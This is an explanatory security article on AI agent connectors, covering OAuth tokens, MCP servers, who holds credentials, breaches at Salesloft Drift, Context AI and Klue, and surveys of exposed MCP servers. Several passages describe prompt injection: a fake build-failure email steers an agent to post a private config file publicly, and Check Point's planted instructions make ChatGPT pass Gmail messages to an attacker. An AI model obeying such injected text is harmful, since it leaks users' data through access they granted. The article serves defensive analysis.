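# AI agent connectors to online services and cloud accounts: data leakage and lasting access beyond the local machine

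## What a connector is and what it leaves outside the machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A connector lets an agent read from or act in a service, meaning an online application or cloud account, such as GitHub for code, Gmail for mail or Amazon Web Services (AWS) for storage and computing. Agent products come with some connectors built in, and third parties supply others. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. In MCP, a program called a server offers the agent tools such as "search mail" or "create file". The server may run on the user's own computer or on somebody else's.

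A laptop's security tools can monitor ordinary software installed on it, and the owner can delete that software, but most of a connector lies outside the laptop. The service keeps a record that it has authorised the agent, another company's servers may store the credentials, and the agent's requests may never pass through the laptop.

Suppose an engineer wants a report each morning on why the previous night's software builds failed. The engineer connects an agent that runs in its provider's cloud to the company's GitHub organisation, which holds 120 repositories, to a work mailbox of 40,000 messages, and to the company's AWS account. At six each morning the agent reads the build-failure notices, looks for the faulty change in the code and saves a report. The job needs only two repositories, one kind of email and one storage bucket (AWS's name for a container of files). If the engineer accepts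 broad access at every step, the agent can also reach the other 118 repositories, the rest of the mail and whatever else the company keeps in AWS.

### From the click to the first request

When the engineer clicks "connect" for the mailbox, the browser opens a sign-in page that belongs to the mail service, not to the agent's provider. OAuth, the standard behind most such connections, lets the user tell the service what another application may do without giving that application the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats the agent in this respect as another client application, subject to the same rules as web and mobile apps.

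The engineer then sees a consent screen listing the scopes, which are the kinds of action the application is asking to perform, such as reading or sending mail. In a company account, an administrator usually has to act first. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), an administrator enables a ChatGPT app for the workspace, and each user then signs in to the external service and consents separately. If the engineer approves, the mail service stores a grant, which is its own record that this user has authorised this application.

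The browser then carries a one-time code back to the provider, whose server exchanges the code for tokens. A safeguard called PKCE makes the program that began the sign-in prove itself with a secret during this exchange, so a thief who has only the code cannot get tokens. The exchange typically returns two tokens. The application presents the access token, which is usually short-lived, with each request. The refresh token lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. The service normally accepts an access token from anyone who presents it.

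The refresh token lets the six o'clock job run while the engineer is asleep and can't sign in again. South points out that an access token can expire before a long-running task finishes.

Somebody has to store all this. The token holder is the party whose systems do so: the user's machine, the agent's provider, a connector vendor or the user's own organisation. In ChatGPT's case the holder is OpenAI. The company encrypts the stored refresh tokens, obtains an access token when a call requires one, keeps it in memory while the call lasts (sometimes in a brief cache) and then discards it. For the engineer's agent, a comparable sequence would run like this:

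1. The model asks for a search of the mailbox for build failures since yesterday.
2. The provider's server uses the refresh token to get an access token, attaches that to the search and sends it to the mail service.
3. The mail service checks the token and returns the matching messages.
4. The provider's server passes their text to the model.

The model never receives a token in that sequence. OpenAI reasons that this minimises an attacker's chance of tricking the model into revealing one, which seems right. But an attacker who can steer the agent has little need for the token, because the agent can already ask for the request and the provider's server will attach the credential.

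Some connectors skip this flow. For remote MCP servers, Anthropic lists two alternatives, a fixed key that an organisation's owner enters once and a server that accepts requests from anyone who has its address. A fixed key removes individual consent screens and individual limits because, as Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* warns, everyone who uses the connector gets that key's access. Access can also be shared under OAuth. Microsoft's *Managed connectors in Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes a setup in which one person signs in to create the connection, and anyone who can chat with the agent can then run the enabled operations with that person's credentials.

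### Where the agent and its tokens can live

The same click can produce quite different arrangements, and product names are a poor guide to which one a user has.

| | Agent and tokens on a laptop | Laptop agent, remote MCP server | Agent in its provider's cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the tokens | The laptop | The laptop for the MCP server; often the server's operator for the service | The provider, and often the operator of any separate MCP server |
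| Where requests to the service start | The laptop | The MCP server | The provider's servers or an MCP server |
| Works with the laptop off | No | No | Yes |
| What security software on the laptop can observe | The agent's process and its connections | The same, as far as the MCP server | The sign-in, and whatever passes through the laptop |

Coding agents that run in a terminal come closest to keeping everything on the laptop. OpenAI's Codex keeps its MCP tokens in the operating system's credential store, such as Keychain on a Mac (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI MCP OAuth*). Anthropic's Claude Code also uses Keychain on a Mac, but on Linux and Windows it writes its tokens to a file in the user's home or profile directory, according to SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*. If the MCP server also runs on the laptop, its requests go straight from the laptop to the service,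 so local tools can log or block them.

That visibility comes with a risk, because a local MCP server is a program with access to the machine. The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious server can execute any command with the privileges of the agent's software. Even with a local server, the text of every file and email the agent reads goes to the model's provider, unless the language model also runs on the laptop.

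When a laptop agent uses a remote MCP server, a request makes two hops, from the laptop to the MCP server and from there to the service. Under the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent's software is the OAuth client and presents an access token to the MCP server. That token should work only on that server. The protocol forbids "token passthrough", in which a server forwards the token it received to the service behind it. A server that connects to another company's service must instead act as an OAuth client itself, with a second set of tokens.

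So an engineer who inspects the laptop will find a token for the MCP server and may wrongly conclude that this is the only one. The token that opens the mailbox sits with whoever operates the server. In October 2025 South noted that MCP had not fully standardised how a server signs in to the service behind it, and that this often relied on custom implementations, so the quality of that second link varies with the operator. (When a service runs its own MCP server, the second hop stays inside the service, and there is no extra company to trust.)

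Some desktop apps connect to online services through the vendor's cloud rather than from the user's computer. When a user adds a remote connector to Claude, for example, the connection starts from Anthropic's cloud infrastructure, even in the desktop app. As a result, according to Anthropic, an MCP server behind a company VPN won't connect, even if the user's own machine can reach it. Claude Code is the exception among Anthropic's products because it connects directly from the user's computer.

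**An agent in its provider's cloud.** This is the engineer's arrangement, and it became common during 2026. OpenAI moved first. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (22 April 2026) presented agents that teams build and share. These agents run in the cloud and can start on a schedule or answer requests in Slack. They began as a research preview and are now generally available on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans.

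Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally needed an open desktop app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). That changed on 7 July. "Scheduled tasks now run with no device online", Anthropic wrote in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. From 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans run only in the cloud, and users can't switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Scheduled tasks that people had created on their own computers moved to the cloud automatically, so a user could go from a partly local arrangement to a cloud one without connecting anything new. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can still turn cloud sessions off and leave local ones available.

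Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes how the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that Anthropic creates when such a session starts and destroys when it ends. The sandbox holds only credentials that expire within hours. Connector tokens never enter it, and Anthropic's servers make the connector calls. This design is sensible because the sandbox contains no mailbox token for misbehaving code to steal. But destroying the sandbox does not end the engineer's connection to GitHub, because connectors stay linked across sessions and devices.

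Running unattended also changes whose access the agent uses and whether anyone is there to approve its actions. In a ChatGPT conversation, a workspace agent can use the account of the person running it. In Slack, it generally relies on a shared connection because Slack can't pause the run while each person signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Approval prompts vary by product. A scheduled Cowork task that reaches a tool marked "Always ask" may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. In autonomous mode, Microsoft's Azure agent executes operations marked "Ask" without approval.

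Companies can run part of an agent's work inside their own networks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how customers of Managed Agents, a developer platform separate from Cowork, can run the agent's tools on their own infrastructure and let the agent reach private MCP servers through an outbound tunnel. Anthropic still runs the loop that directs the agent.

### What local defences can still observe

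A local sandbox confines programs on the laptop. Antivirus software and its corporate equivalent, endpoint detection and response (EDR), examine files and processes there, and a company firewall filters traffic that crosses the company's network. At six in the morning, the engineer's agent sends a request from the provider's data centre to GitHub's. These tools haven't failed or been evaded, but they have nothing to examine because the request starts no process on the laptop and sends no packets across the office network.

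Security vendors make this point loudly. Mehta (2026), in *The Insider Has Left the Building*, argues that such activity looks like ordinary authorised calls between two clouds, with valid credentials, and that EDR and network inspection therefore miss it. Mehta is a co-founder of Cequence, which sells a gateway as the remedy, so the conclusion needs some caution. On the EDR half of the diagnosis, though, Anthropic agrees against its own commercial interest. It tells administrators that EDR tools can't observe Cowork's cloud sessions and that a company whose compliance depends on endpoint visibility should account for this beforehand. (EDR can't inspect the virtual machine that executes code in Cowork's local sessions either, so running locally doesn't restore full visibility.)

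"Little or none" is still the right phrase, because some traces remain:

- The engineer's browser visits the consent screen from the laptop, so local tools may record the moment of connection even though they miss all later use.
- Cloud sessions reach local files, local MCP servers and the user's browser only through the open desktop app, and device settings can restrict that route.
- If the company hosts an MCP server on its own network and opens the firewall to the provider's addresses, the firewall can log those inbound calls.

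Blocking the provider's website at the office stops employees there from opening the agent, but it doesn't stop scheduled runs, which neither start at the office nor pass through its network. The service and the agent's provider each keep their own logs, and these hold fuller records of the runs than the office does.

### Leakage and persistence

Connectors can cause two kinds of harm, leakage and persistence. Leakage means that data from a service reaches someone who should not have it. Persistence means that access, or an effect of access, continues after the agent's session ends or the user removes the connector.

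Either can begin with prompt injection: text in an email, document or web page that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. The user's request and the contents of an email reach the model in the same stream of text, so the model has no fully reliable way to tell which has authority. Suppose a stranger sends the engineer a message disguised as a build-failure notice. Near the bottom, it tells the agent to fetch a configuration file from another repository and paste it into a public comment "for debugging". If the agent complies, the stranger gets the file without a password or malware, and GitHub receives only requests with a valid token. Providers train models to resist such text, and a particular attempt may well fail, but the agent reads new mail every morning, and anyone who knows the engineer's address can send another message.

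An agent can leak data without an attacker, for example by misreading its task and sending a correct report to the wrong person. What it can leak depends on what it can reach, so access beyond what the job needs increases the risk. The two repositories might hold nothing sensitive, but a mailbox of 40,000 messages very likely contains contracts, customer details and perhaps password-reset links that open accounts the engineer never connected.

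Access can persist in several ways. A token can stay valid after the user disconnects. Anthropic tells operators of MCP servers that disconnecting removes the tokens from Anthropic's systems, but access and refresh tokens at the operator's identity provider remain valid until they expire. A scheduled task can keep running because nobody remembers it. The agent can also change the service itself, for example by creating a mail-forwarding rule or a new AWS key, and that change keeps working without the agent or its token.

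Data leakage and lasting access require different measures. Revocation makes a token or grant invalid at the service that issued it, which ends that access but can't recover a file that somebody has already copied. A connector that can only read mail can't create a forwarding rule, but it can still give the agent every sensitive message in the mailbox. Each harm can also worsen the other, since one forwarding rule leaks every message that arrives after it is created.

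Suppose the engineer leaves the company and the IT department wipes the returned laptop. The wipe removes everything stored on the laptop, but not the three grants, the provider's stored tokens or the schedule. The agent will therefore open the mailbox at six the next morning unless somebody closes the engineer's accounts or revokes the access.

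## Deciding who holds the tokens

An attacker who breaks into the systems that store the engineer's tokens may be able to open the mailbox without going through the engineer, the laptop or the agent. Attackers have used tokens stolen from at least three companies against those companies' customers: Salesloft in 2025, and Context AI and Klue in 2026. Salesloft and Context AI offered AI agents. Klue sells business intelligence, but it held its customers' tokens in much the same way.

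### Three breaches of token holders

Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that sales teams connect to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used Drift's tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues, who investigate attacks for Google, think credentials were the main aim. If so, the attackers were using tokens that opened only customer records to look for a way into other companies' cloud accounts, which could work because people paste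 keys into support tickets.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. The investigators told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Within a company, the attackers could reach only the mailboxes that somebody had connected to Drift.

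The break-in began long before the data theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Later they got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens from there. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account, how they got from there to the tokens, or why the tokens were in that environment. Customers would have wanted this information when deciding whether to reconnect.

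In June 2025, Context AI released an office suite in which AI agents could build documents and act in the user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). Around February 2026, password-stealing malware called Lumma infected a Context AI employee's computer. In March, the attacker entered Context AI's AWS environment and copied users' tokens. These dates come from Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), which originally put the first compromise in June 2024 and corrected it on 21 April.

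According to Vercel (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached internal systems where they could list and decrypt customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel states that the attacker read only "non-sensitive" variables, but Trend Micro points out that a variable counted as non-sensitive unless a developer had marked it sensitive, so a live database password could easily be among them. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is a single public report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

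The two companies place the responsibility differently. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of a small outside AI tool, and adds that the theft may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. Context AI stresses that Vercel was not its customer, that the employee had used a company account for a consumer product, and that Vercel's own OAuth settings appear to have allowed such a broad grant. Vercel's bulletin doesn't address the breadth of the grant. Both accounts can be right, since Context AI lost the token and Vercel could have stopped its employee from granting such broad access.

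Context AI had noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the AWS environment. It learned only in April, from information Vercel provided, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens before the closure. The steps Context AI lists for March do not include revoking those tokens. Closing the environment could not invalidate any copied tokens. They had to be revoked at Google, which a company is unlikely to do if it believes they are safe.

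The Klue breach was faster. Klue's product gathers information about business competitors and connects to customers' Salesforce accounts and other services. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token (a long-lived credential that a program can use in place of a person's login) to add code to Klue's integration service on 11 June 2026. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and that morning Klue shut down the affected systems and replaced its OAuth credentials. By then the attacker had been copying customer records for much of a day. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* quotes the security firm ReliaQuest, which described automated extraction over roughly 24 hours, including a burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes.

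Sources disagree on some details:

- Klue first blamed a "legacy credential". The security company Huntress, a victim, described a dormant API credential from an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, refers to a service-account credential. These may all be the GitHub token of Klue's later summary. CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker had obtained it.
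- Klue credits Salesforce with the warning. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, credits ReliaQuest. FINRA has Klue detecting the breach itself.
- Poireault counts ReliaQuest among the victims, and CRN reports that it was not one.

Klue's summary deserves the most weight on how the attacker got in because it followed a full investigation, although Klue was describing its own breach. FINRA counted more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected. Several, including Huntress, LastPass and BeyondTrust, sell security products. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes but found no damage to its own products. Security expertise did not protect these companies, because the attacker used valid tokens from another company's servers.

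Vendors should encrypt stored tokens, but encryption would probably not have helped much at Klue. A service that connects to Salesforce without a user present has to be able to decrypt its own tokens, and the attacker's code was running inside that service. It is more useful to ask a vendor who can change the code that handles the tokens, and how soon it would notice an unapproved change, than whether it encrypts them. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation, moved to credentials that expire quickly, and added logging and monitoring around its code.

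Token holders also keep the application's own secret, which many services require as proof of the application's identity before they accept a refresh token or issue a new access token. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an AI agent framework for hacking, to search GitHub for such secrets. Their agents then acted inside organisations through the compromised applications. So a company can choose a careful vendor, grant it little access, and still be harmed if one of the vendor's developers uploads a file containing the secret to GitHub.

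### Stealing the login instead

An attacker can use the engineer's agent without breaking into any token holder. In late August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that criminals had copied their login sessions. The criminals used infostealers, malware that gathers saved passwords and cookies from a computer. A website uses a login cookie to recognise a browser that has already signed in, so a thief who loads the cookie into another browser can usually skip both the password and the second factor.

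eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic named several common malware families, including Vidar, RedLine and Lumma on Windows and Atomic Stealer on Macs. Trend Micro also names Lumma in the Context AI case. Anthropic had no reason to think that the malware came through Claude. According to Paganini's *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (2026), the company said that its investigation was continuing and that phones and tablets did not appear to be involved. Anthropic signed the affected users out, revoked stolen tokens, deleted saved payment cards and refunded charges it judged unauthorised.

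Anthropic observed strangers using up allowances that customers had paid for. One customer, the consultant Grant De Swardt, saw his usage climb from 45% to 55% after he had stopped the Claude services he was running. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that Anthropic told him somebody had used a compromised session key to create OAuth tokens for Claude Code. De Swardt disputes that he was compromised. If Anthropic is right, a thief can use a copied session cookie to create new credentials, which keep working if the response ends only the browser session.

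Nobody has reported that these thieves read a victim's connected mail or code. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) suggests that the likely motive was free use of a paid model, but adds that the accounts might also be used for fraud and follow-on attacks. eSecurity Planet says a stolen employee account could give access to business data and connected tools. Both are inferences, but the second is plausible because Claude's connectors stay linked across devices. A thief whose browser passes for the engineer's could presumably ask the agent to find contracts in the mailbox, then give any approval the agent requested.

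Okta, which sells a product that detects stolen sessions, examined infostealer data from 5,871 infected machines that a seller gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 as an advertisement. It found 561 Anthropic login tokens on 404 machines, 164 of them unexpired, and 9,829 Google tokens on 4,144 machines, 9,213 of them unexpired. These counts come from one free sample, and an unexpired token may still fail because the service has cancelled it or accepts logins only from certain addresses. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for the engineer, because a thief who infects a laptop is roughly ten times as likely to find a Google login there as a Claude login, and a working Google login may open the mailbox with no agent involved.

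Moving connector tokens off the laptop therefore keeps an infostealer on it from taking them, but the malware can still steal the logins stored there. A newer technique ties a login to one device, so a copied cookie doesn't work on another. Chrome has supported it on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but websites have to adopt it too. Until they do, anyone running an agent with broad connectors needs to keep malware off the computers people use to sign in to it, wherever the tokens are stored.

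### The laptop, the provider or a connector vendor

A large advantage of keeping tokens on a laptop is that another company's breach doesn't expose them. An intruder at Klue could collect many customers' tokens at once, but someone who breaks into the engineer's laptop gets only the engineer's. This arrangement suits a coding agent that somebody uses at the keyboard. It doesn't suit the six o'clock job, and after an incident, a company with 300 laptops has to search all of them.

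The security of a token depends largely on how the agent stores it. SecretSpec notes that OAuth governs how a program obtains and renews a credential, but not how the program keeps it safe in between. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) showed that a malicious software package could rewrite Claude Code's plain-text settings and capture connector tokens in transit. Anthropic ruled the report out of scope, which Mitiga concedes is defensible because an attacker who can already run code on a machine can do many other things there. Okta recommends storing refresh tokens in the system keychain or a password manager and, where the service supports it, using access tokens that work only for the original application.

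With a built-in connector, the agent's provider usually holds the tokens. The engineer already trusts that provider with the text of every message the agent reads, so there is no other company to trust. But the engineer must trust the provider with considerably more than those messages, because the token may open the whole mailbox. A provider also holds tokens for many customers, which makes it worth attacking. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, found that someone had accessed its users' stored secrets without authorisation, and it advised users to replace their credentials. The case doesn't prove that the intruder took or used every secret, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) note in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*.

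Connector vendors offer convenience. They build and maintain links to services that the agent's provider doesn't support, and one subscription can serve several agents. But a breach at the vendor can expose the customer's accounts, and sometimes the customer depends on more than one such company. Context AI's agents, for example, reached users' applications through another company's service. Drift, Context AI and Klue, all of which were breached, roughly fit this category. Nobody has counted the vendors that kept their tokens safe, so the rate of breaches is unknown, but these three show that the damage can spread to dozens of customers before any of them can react.

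For the engineer, then, a separate vendor is the hardest choice to justify if the agent's provider has its own connectors for GitHub, the mailbox and AWS. If one of the three is missing, these questions are worth putting to the vendor in writing:

- Does it store the tokens itself, or does another company do so for it?
- Which credentials would let somebody change the code that uses the tokens, and does any of them date from an abandoned project?
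- Can it revoke every customer's tokens the same day, and has it practised this?
- If it finds an intruder, will it revoke first and establish the details later?

The last question is there because of Context AI's experience. If a vendor revokes tokens over a false alarm, customers spend a few minutes signing in again. Failing to revoke them left Vercel's customers searching through every secret they had stored there.

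### A vault and a proxy

An organisation can also hold the credentials itself. It keeps them in a vault, a store built for secrets, and runs a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests to the service. The agent sends each request without a credential. The proxy checks the destination, attaches the right credential from the vault and forwards the request. The response returns through the proxy, and the credential never enters the agent's sandbox.

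Claude Tag, Anthropic's version of Claude for Slack channels, is a working example of the proxy, although Anthropic runs it. Each Slack thread gets its own sandbox. For most outbound requests, the proxy does one of three things:

1. If the request matches a rule that an administrator has written for a credential, the proxy attaches the credential and sends the request on.
2. If the administrator has allowed the destination but assigned it no credential, the request goes out without one.
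3. If no rule covers the destination, the proxy blocks the request.

An administrator can restrict a credential to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests. Nobody can display a credential again after it is saved. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, which allows access only to the private repositories that an administrator has granted. For the engineer's job, that would mean two repositories instead of 120.

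Claude Tag uses service accounts, which belong to the agent rather than to an employee. Anthropic recommends creating a dedicated account in each connected service, so that the company can identify the agent's actions in the logs and cut off the agent without locking out a person. This would also have helped in the example of the engineer who leaves, since no grant would have depended on that person's account. But everyone in a channel shares the credentials that apply there. The first credential that an administrator adds for a service on the main connectors tab applies throughout Slack as soon as they save it. A finance login added that way is available to anyone who can talk to Claude in any channel, until someone narrows its scope.

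This design keeps credentials from the agent, but Anthropic still stores them. A company can't avoid this by running the sandbox on its own machines, because Claude can't use administrator-added connectors in Claude Tag sessions that run there. A company that wants to hold the tokens has to run the vault and the proxy itself. It could, for example, put them behind an MCP server on its own network, which the provider's agent reaches through a tunnel. Context AI has moved in this direction since its breach and now offers its agents only to enterprises, on a platform designed to run in the customers' own environments.

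The main gain is control after something goes wrong. The company can replace the AWS key in one place, stop all its agents at once and read its own logs, without waiting for a vendor to notice or explain the problem. Its tokens also aren't stored with those of a thousand other companies. But the company must now do what Salesloft and Klue failed to do. Somebody has to patch the proxy, guard the accounts that can change it, delete test credentials and keep the proxy running at six every morning. A bank with a security team can probably manage this. A ten-person company may well end up with a forgotten server that holds every key it owns, and would be safer using the provider's built-in connectors with narrow permissions.

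Different tokens can have different holders. The engineer's company could leave the mailbox connection with the provider and put only the AWS credential behind its own proxy, since a leaked AWS key can expose customer data or run up a large bill overnight. Whichever holder the company chooses, a token that expires sooner is less useful to a thief.

### What one test of a vault found

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether an agent's code could get at a credential that their company's vault was supposed to hide. The agent sees a list of connector names and no secrets. When its code calls a service, a component outside the sandbox adds the credential, but only for the address configured for that connector.

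On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, having written down the expected outcome of each probe beforehand. One experiment had access to a GitHub connector, the other to a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. Their code looked for credentials in the sandbox's environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store them, and in the requests it prepared. It called three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to check whether the vault was attaching the credential to requests for the wrong address. It also called OpenAI's service, which the connectors didn't cover, and tried the internal addresses where Google's and Amazon's clouds give out credentials to programs running on them.

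All 16 scored probes had the expected result. GitHub accepted the request and identified the account, although the code making the request had no credential. The three websites that repeat requests back to the sender received no credential, OpenAI's service refused the calls because they had none, and the two cloud addresses didn't respond. The successful GitHub call matters most because without it, the other results would fit a sandbox with no network connection.

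Kenney and colleagues also report that the FRED connector failed. The vault put the key in a request header, but FRED takes it in the web address, so FRED rejected the call, though no secret leaked. Only the GitHub experiment demonstrated a working call with a hidden credential, so a team that installs a vault will have to test each connection before relying on it.

The authors also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. They used their own judgement to score each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two, so the results rank their concerns and are not direct measurements.

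| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through content the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| The connector has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
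| Logs or error messages reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Somebody configures the connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

The large drops are believable because they concern copies of the secret. A key pasted into a chat can end up in the conversation history, the logs, the agent's memory and the code it writes, and each copy may outlast the task. With a vault, there is no reason to paste the key. The excessive-access score barely moves because a vault doesn't change what the service allows a token to do, so a token that can write to 120 repositories can still write to all of them.

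The paper describes its sixteen probes as a small functional test. They didn't cover redirects, where an approved address might pass a request on to another one, or attempts to capture OAuth tokens during renewal. They also didn't check how the vault encrypts and stores tokens, how it separates one customer from another, or who can administer it. Drift and Klue lost their tokens on the provider's side. The experiments give some reason to think that a misbehaving agent can't read the key from this vault, but they don't show what an intruder at Corvic could take.

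### Misusing access without seeing the token

Even if a vault protects the tokens perfectly, the agent can still act on the connected account. Researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated this with ChatGPT, whose connector tokens never reach the model. They planted instructions that made ChatGPT fetch messages from a victim's connected Gmail account and pass them to an attacker's session within one ordinary reply, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The researchers didn't need to steal a password or token because ChatGPT used the access the victim had given it.

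The same would be true of the fake build-failure notice, even if the engineer's company owned the vault and ran the proxy. An agent that follows the notice sends GitHub two requests, one to read the configuration file and one to post it as a comment. If the proxy checks only the destination, it attaches the credential to both requests because GitHub is on its list, and the agent publishes the file. The proxy would block the requests only if somebody had configured it to limit which repositories the agent may read and to prevent it from posting comments.

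## Approving a connector and keeping track of it

Before anyone at the engineer's company clicks "connect", the company should find out who runs the connector, how it checks its callers, whether it attaches each token to the right person, what tools it offers, and whether those tools can change later. The company should also keep a record of what it has approved.

### Who runs it, and who else receives the data

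A connector named "GitHub" may come from GitHub, the agent's provider or a developer unknown to the company. Whoever runs it can read everything that passes through it. The server's web address is better evidence of who runs it than the name, and the engineer can compare that address with the one in the service's own documentation. If the connector uses a Google account, the Workspace administrator's console also shows whether Google has verified the app by reviewing it against certain policies. But Google warns that many well-known apps haven't gone through this review, so a lack of verification is only weak evidence against an app.

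The operator may also pass the data on. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service to fulfil a request. For example, Zoom may pass a search for a meeting to outside models, according to a Russian-language news report, Antipov's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (2026). A company that already uses Zoom's AI features has presumably accepted those models, so this may expose nothing new. It matters more to a company that has vetted only the agent's provider, or that must keep its data in one region. Antipov reports Anthropic's warning that Claude's regional settings don't apply to what connected services do on their own infrastructure.

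### How it checks who is calling

An MCP server that requires no credential is harmless if it offers train times, but if it holds a login to the company's customer records, a stranger who finds its address can read those records without stealing a credential.

Two research projects in 2026 tried to measure how common this is. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines on the internet, for text that MCP servers typically return. They sent the opening message of an MCP session to each of the 28,715 addresses they found, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed key and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

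The 40.55% figure probably overstates the risk. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a real customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query over 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers more closely and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked information or a hijacked account, and the disclosures produced nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers reached the 119 by a long process of elimination:

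1. They kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with the server automatically, without a person approving it. The other 1,310 would have needed manual work.
2. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication.
3. They set aside 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict enterprise access controls.
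4. They dropped seven that completed the sign-in without any action by the user.

So the tests covered about one in twenty of the OAuth servers, and the selection leaned towards those most open to strangers. The 316 behind enterprise controls may well be the better-defended ones. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers, but the researchers had selected only servers that offered it. Even with those limits, 119 out of 119 is a bad result. A company considering a server that lets unknown programs register themselves should assume that it has a flaw until someone has checked. (The 387 duplicates also suggest that the original 7,973 contains a good many, since at that stage the researchers had only merged entries with the same network address and port.)

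Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, searched more sources for *Exposed by Design*, combining FOFA and Shodan with nine others, including software registries, MCP directories and the public logs of website certificates. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers. Padilla then tested how 414 of them behaved and reported 68 vulnerabilities. One type would let an attacker make the server send requests to the internal address where AWS gives out credentials. The evidence for this type was a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with the normal 0.3, which suggests that the server tried the address but doesn't show that a credential was returned.

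| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the servers came from | Two internet-scanning search engines | Eleven sources, including the same two search engines |
| Servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| Servers tested further | 119, all with OAuth and dynamic registration | 414 |
| Share without OAuth | 69.55% of those confirmed | 91.8% of those audited |
| Main result of the tests | 325 authentication flaws, at least one per server | 68 vulnerabilities of many kinds |

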